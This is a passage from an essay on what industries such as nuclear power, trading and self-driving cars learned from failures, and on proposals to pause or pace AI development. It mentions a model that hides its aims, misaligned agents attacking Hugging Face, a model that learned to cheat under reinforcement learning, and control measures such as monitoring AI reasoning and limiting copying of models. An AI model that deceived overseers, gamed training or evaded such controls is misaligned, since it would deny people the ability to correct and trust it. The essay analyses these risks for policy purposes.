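In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan studied why most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. The US Navy chose this type for its submarines in the early 1950s, partly because it was compact. Engineers knew it best when the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, and the Shippingport plant opened in 1957 with a reactor developed from a naval project. American subsidies later helped spread the design to Europe. Each new reactor gave engineers more practice with it, so rival designs that might have been better in the long run never caught up.

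A power company has less need for a compact reactor than a submarine does. A light-water core produces a lot of heat in a small space and needs cooling long after it shuts down. The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania could generate about 15 times as much electricity as Shippingport, so a loss of cooling was much more dangerous.

The industry had a warning about this too. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but the warning didn't reach them. On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators made a similar mistake. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

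Nine months later, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced engineers to inspect every American nuclear plant and presents the plants' grades to the companies' chief executives in front of one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) explains that competitors accepted this because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The average reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by about 2000.

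The institute keeps its grades secret, however, and its inspections miss some problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Light-water reactors also need constant cooling, however well they are inspected, and three of them melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power.

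### Electronic trading

Stock exchanges had used computers for decades before 2010. After the crash of 1987, which automated selling had made worse, they introduced circuit breakers that halt the whole market when prices fall too far. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, most of it within minutes, and soon recovered much of the loss. The circuit breakers, which the exchanges had designed for a slower market, didn't stop the fall because they required a drop of at least 10%, and so late in the day even 10% wouldn't have triggered them.

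US regulators published a joint report on this "flash crash" less than five months later. One fund's program was set to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall.

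After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Within weeks, regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, and that November they told brokers to put automatic limits on their own trading. Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers, still lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent out millions of unwanted orders. Before trading opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. Regulators fined Knight $12 million because its controls didn't meet the rule they had written after the flash crash.

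Further rules in 2014 made exchanges test their systems more thoroughly and report failures, but the rules didn't cover most brokers. On 24 August 2015, the pauses for individual shares interrupted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what some funds were worth. The exchanges later adjusted the pauses. Regulators in this industry can use trial and error because pausing a market for a few minutes is usually safe, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades.

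### Driving

Google tried driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes while a person supervises, as a step toward a driverless service. In tests in 2013, it filmed employees napping and putting on make-up while their cars drove along the motorway. Google learned mainly that people supervise such systems badly. It gave up on driver assistance and decided to build cars that needed no supervision, in the project that became Waymo.

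Tesla sold driver assistance to the public. In 2016 one of its cars drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board then recommended limiting where such systems work and checking more carefully that drivers pay attention. The board can't force companies to do either, and another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in 2019. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers. Within months, the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

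Automation seems to work better when it backs up a human than when a human backs it up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that automatic emergency braking, which steps in when the driver fails to react, cuts collisions with the car in front by about half. It has found little evidence that having the car steer while the driver watches prevents crashes.

Uber used human supervisors while it developed driverless cars. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. The car's supervisor was watching a television programme on her phone. Months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

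Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the state said the company had withheld information about the dragging from officials. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

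Waymo has done much better so far. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about three, compared with an expected 58).

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data for others to check. The comparison leaves out motorways and includes drunk and tired human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The cars have also driven too few miles to say much about deaths alone. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate one would expect only about three deaths over this distance.

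Even Waymo has had trouble fixing a known fault. Its cars sometimes drove past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing, and the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. Waymo said it had finished updating the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

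### When industries learn

People in these industries learned most from failures that were fairly common, limited in scale and easy to see. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because people crash often and the police record the crashes. Airlines have few crashes but many near misses to learn from. Icing on the Air France sensors was also common and limited in scale, but the crews' mistakes usually had no visible effect, and the industry didn't correct them until 228 people had died.

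Investigators also need evidence that the company can't withhold. French investigators recovered Air France's flight recorders from the ocean floor after 23 months, but Californian officials learned about the dragging from another government agency rather than from Cruise. Even in aviation, countries often neglect their duty to investigate. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023, with regional rates ranging from 19% in Africa to 81% in Russia and its neighbours.

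When designs change slowly, investigators have time to finish their work. The final report on the Air France crash came out 37 months after the crash, and it remained useful because airlines were still flying the same type of plane. But slow change also has drawbacks. Nuclear companies kept a reactor design that had suited submarines, and Boeing got a dangerous new feature approved as a small change to an old plane.

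AI has some of these advantages. Models make many small, visible mistakes, such as inventing a legal case or deleting the wrong file, and companies can learn from them much as airlines learn from near misses. Developers also keep logs far more detailed than a flight recorder's, and they can often rerun a failure repeatedly. In principle, AI companies could learn from ordinary faults faster than airlines do.

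For misalignment, the comparison is less encouraging. A model that hides its aims resembles the Air France crews before 2009, because nothing visibly goes wrong until conditions change. Nobody has a measure of alignment equivalent to injuries per million miles. Outside investigators of AI incidents still depend on access that companies choose to give, and the companies check much of their own work, as Boeing did. AI also changes far faster than aircraft. An investigation of OpenAI's best model in November 2023, a version of GPT-4, would be finishing about now if it had started then and taken as long as the French investigation.

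AI companies could still copy some of what worked. A confidential system for reporting near misses would be cheap and wouldn't require agreement about superintelligence. The nuclear industry's private inspectors are also a promising model, because an AI disaster at one company would probably hurt its rivals. But American nuclear plants rarely compete to build a more powerful reactor first, and their inspectors are backed by a regulator that can shut plants down.

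### The industries that are missing

Four industries are a small sample, and people tend to study aviation because it became safe. Mistakes in medicine are common and usually harm one patient at a time, but hospitals have been much slower than aviation to learn from them, so frequent, limited failures are evidently not enough to make an industry learn quickly. Patients are often already ill, which makes it hard to tell which deaths were avoidable, and staff may fear punishment if they speak up. Makers of asbestos and leaded petrol sold their products for decades while evidence of harm accumulated, because the damage appeared slowly and they had reasons to dispute it.

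The same bias affects the driving data. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020 and Cruise has closed, so the most impressive current figures come from a company that survived. In 2017 nobody could have been sure which of the three companies would be the careful one.

All four industries also had the chance to continue after their worst accidents. Investigators could study the wreckage, and regulators could ground the planes or pause the market. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would get this chance with superintelligence. No industry's history can settle the question, because nobody would be alive to study a technology whose first major failure killed everyone.

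## Would prolonging the period on purpose help?

Several proposals would hold AI at a level people can still control, for periods ranging from two weeks to decades. Regulators did something similar when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while investigators worked out what had gone wrong, but the AI pause would come before a disaster.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the campaign group ControlAI would keep AI tools and forbid autonomous general systems. Scher and colleagues would stop companies from training stronger general models. Under Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and China let AI reach the level of top human experts and then stop for five years. Others favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it for good. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and OpenAI's *People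 must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

| Proposal | What it caps | For how long | What ends the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | No fixed date | Confidence that people can control such systems |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence, and AIs that improve AIs or escape their environment | 20 years | International institutions able to supervise stronger AI |
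| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research on more capable general AI | Possibly decades | An alignment field with years of success, and agreement that its methods work on superintelligence |
| Plan A | All AI capabilities, under a ceiling that rises until 2035 | Agreement in 2029, full stop from 2035 to 2040 | Great confidence that the AIs of the time are aligned |
| Amodei | Use of each new leading model to improve later ones | 60–90 days per model at first | The wait runs out, unless an agency lengthens it |
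| OpenAI | How far AI may exceed people | No fixed date | Developers show that their safeguards are good enough for the next step |

### Keep the tools, ban the rest

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) objects only to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. It would allow AlphaFold, which is neither general nor autonomous. To stop companies from building systems that combine all three traits, Aguirre would limit training compute to 10^27 operations and also limit how fast anyone could run a model. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) would use its proposed 20-year delay to build the institutions that governments now lack.

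Both plans depend on AI systems remaining tools, but customers often prefer agents. Governments would therefore have to monitor how people use permitted models as well as how companies train them.

Scher and colleagues would limit training to 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so nobody could legally train another model on its scale. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

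The most controversial part of their plan is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. They accept that such bans are normally a bad idea. But each year, better methods have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run that takes 59,000 chips today would need only one chip ten years from now (3^10 ≈ 59,000), and inspecting data centres would no longer be enough.

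They also wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research. Once AI can do that, they argue, governments must control how people run models as well as how companies train them, which requires more intrusive checks. If METR's November findings about Anthropic are right, the world is close to that point, and their 2025 plan may already need those checks.

Unlike a treaty, a national law would not need other countries to agree. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. If so, the law would take away part of the useful period instead of prolonging it, and businesses that rely on those models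 would have a reason to oppose it. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even that would bind only one country, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

### Plan A

Plan A lets AI become far more capable before stopping it. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but an American president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it shares some of America's fears and would rather have an enforced tie than keep losing the race.

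The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal relies on controlling chips, which are hard to make and hide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both governments order the few companies and factories that make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5% of these chips.

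Companies then keep training models in these data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Most of the progress comes from adding chips. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. The two countries stop raising the ceiling in 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts.

For the next five years, up to billions of these AIs work on alignment. Extra time should help most at this stage. Because the plan doesn't assume that the AIs are trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people monitor their written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

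Around 2040, if researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. The AIs then decide when it is safe to go further. In the scenario, they start soon afterwards, but they could wait until 2100.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two main reasons for rejecting a permanent halt, which also explain why the plan doesn't stop AI for fifty years. The first is that agreements tend not to last. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The second is that a country that had hidden 1.5% of the chips might reach superintelligence in secret after a decade or more. Astral Codex Ten adds that improving technology would eventually let a university laboratory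 train a dangerous model, and that nuclear war and engineered diseases would remain threats during a halt.

Some readers thought Plan A was too permissive about research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publishing every new algorithm could show the whole world how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the project replied that a full halt might even be better than Plan A. Another commenter wanted to let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the chip supply, and guessed that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15–30 years.

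Plan A may also start too late. It begins with an agreement in 2029, but if the same group's November forecasts are right, AI could by then have passed the level at which the plan stops.

### What happens if the deal breaks

Tom Davidson raises a serious objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software while the world builds data centres, so a country that abandoned the deal would have an enormous stock of chips for running an intelligence explosion.

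The AI Futures Project estimates that the world's computing power will grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On those estimates, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without a deal if the deal broke down in 2033 (5²), and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040 (5⁴ = 625). A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

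The result depends heavily on the fivefold figure. Under the square-root rule that Cotra uses for research speed, a tenfold increase in computing power gives only a 3.2-fold gain. A one-year takeoff would then shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even five weeks is far too short for a legislature to respond, but two governments might manage it.

Chips aren't the only problem, because a country that broke the deal could also start using every algorithm the joint body had banned. And more countries and companies could start an intelligence explosion as they acquired enough chips during the 2030s.

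A deal that might break can be better or worse than no deal, depending on how dangerous the world is without one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 75% with no deal, 15% with a deal that holds and 90% with one that breaks. The deal is worth making if its chance of breaking is below 80%. Suppose instead that shortages of computing power would have prevented a sudden intelligence explosion anyway, so the risk with no deal is only 10%. If a deal that holds cuts the risk to 2% and one that breaks raises it to 40%, the deal does more harm than good once its chance of breaking exceeds about 21%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why someone pessimistic about alignment can accept a more fragile agreement than an optimist should.

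Plan A proposes letting America and China destroy each other's chips. America would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission. If either country cheated, the other would cut off the permission and destroy the data centres.

Forethought's essay gives reasons to doubt that this would work. The victim would have to detect the cheating and respond within days, possibly while millions of expert-level AIs helped the cheat hide it. More importantly, the victim might choose not to respond. Nuclear deterrence works because each country fears retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat could destroy that country's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding,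 the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

His main alternative is to freeze hardware first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A country that broke this agreement would have far fewer chips to exploit.

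The main drawback of limiting chips is that software may be a more dangerous way to make AI stronger. A company with enough chips can run a very large model that reasons in words people can read, but one with few chips may have to rely on smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. That would remove one of today's best safeguards. New software is also easier to steal than a data centre.

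Davidson isn't sure which order is safer, but leans towards starting with software because governments could change their minds. If unreadable models proved too hard to align, they could build more data centres. If they started with hardware and found they couldn't police it, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world.

### The time left to answer a cheat

An agreement can become weaker even if everybody keeps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop improving AI but continue safety research. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated and the leader stayed still. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress by copying the leader, and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

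Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the cheating starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

A shorter catch-up time means inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond for the agreement to be worth its cost to both countries, and that stops being true after 18.9 months. Other assumptions give very different answers:

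- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the countries won't sign one.
- If they also commit to the same safety research and can check it, the agreement can last 25.5 months.
- If the leader takes two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original cost.

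Gan chose how much countries value survival and control without evidence, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. The result also assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first.

Plan A might have more time than the example suggests. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows almost ninefold in 18.9 months. The AI Futures Project expects much slower growth after 2033, averaging perhaps 60% a year. At that rate, the same growth would take nearly five years, about as long as the planned pause. But under Plan A, every algorithm would also be published and China would come closer to the US in computing power, and Gan finds that agreements between near equals are harder to keep. Plan A therefore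 depends more on cheap, reliable inspection than the length of the pause alone would suggest.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei used to see little point in slowing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

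The September essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In the November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60–90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

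Anthropic is trying a shorter version, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Investors didn't seem to expect much harm to profits. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

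Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. Alignment alone would therefore not justify lifting every limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

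A limit of this kind needs a measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thinks a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could reduce safety overall, since such training taught Anthropic's experimental model to cheat.

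### One year or many?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His proposed waiting period would add less time than that. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait for each model delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the 60-day result, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months for every model.

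Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives similar figures from the AI Futures Project. A 60–90 day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both sets of results come from the project's own model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The waiting period is also only one of Amodei's five principles, so the full programme might cause a longer delay.

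Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait as inadequate, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

The deeper disagreement is about how much risk should remain at the end. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because even with AI's help, nobody is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Amodei claimed that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is a lower standard. Both could be right. In Gan's model, an unrestrained race between two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A joint pause of one year reduces that to 27%, two years to 7% and three years to 2.3%. The first year removes most of the risk, but few people would accept the remaining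 27%.

Those figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause leaves a 79% risk. The figures also depend on safety research working about as well as the AI Futures Project thinks.

Amodei's November essay, however, says that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and relies mostly on action within the US. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the essay asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland objects that America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed. Even in Gan's fairly generous example, the leader can pause alone for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Halving how fast the follower can copy the leader, for example through better security, extends this to about 15 months. One or two years of delay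 could therefore use up the whole American lead.

A leader that slows down alone can increase the global risk. In the same model, a domestic cap on monthly risk cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This is because the leader slows down late, and the less careful follower catches up while both systems are at their most dangerous.

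Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a long slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too large to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build it safely.

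### The case against any slowdown

Slowing AI also delays the good it could do. In explaining why he works on AI, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 30 million more people would die if it were delayed by five years. Cutting the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point would save about 40 million people now alive, on average. Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, therefore has a strong reason to oppose a delay. That reason is stronger if AI could cure ageing, which is why Bostrom's calculations often favour short waits.

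Plan A's supporters reply that AI at the level of top experts would already cure diseases and make everyone rich. In their scenario, each person receives a yearly dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. This reply works only if AI is as powerful as they expect. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if AI turns out to be much less important, the debate hardly matters. One of its readers disagreed, arguing that slowing a merely useful technology would make the world worse for no reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, that reader has the better argument.

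A slowdown also gives governments new powers. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking researchers and gathering chips in monitored sites could help an authoritarian government. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. But they are comparing their plan with a race that ends in superintelligence. Someone who expects slow progress and many competing companies would see little benefit to justify the surveillance.

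Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but worries that it would help China catch up in chips and algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China would have a better chance of winning the race than it has today, and he fears this could end with one dictator ruling the world. A hardware freeze might preserve more of America's lead, but this would make the freeze less attractive to China, and every long slowdown needs China's agreement.
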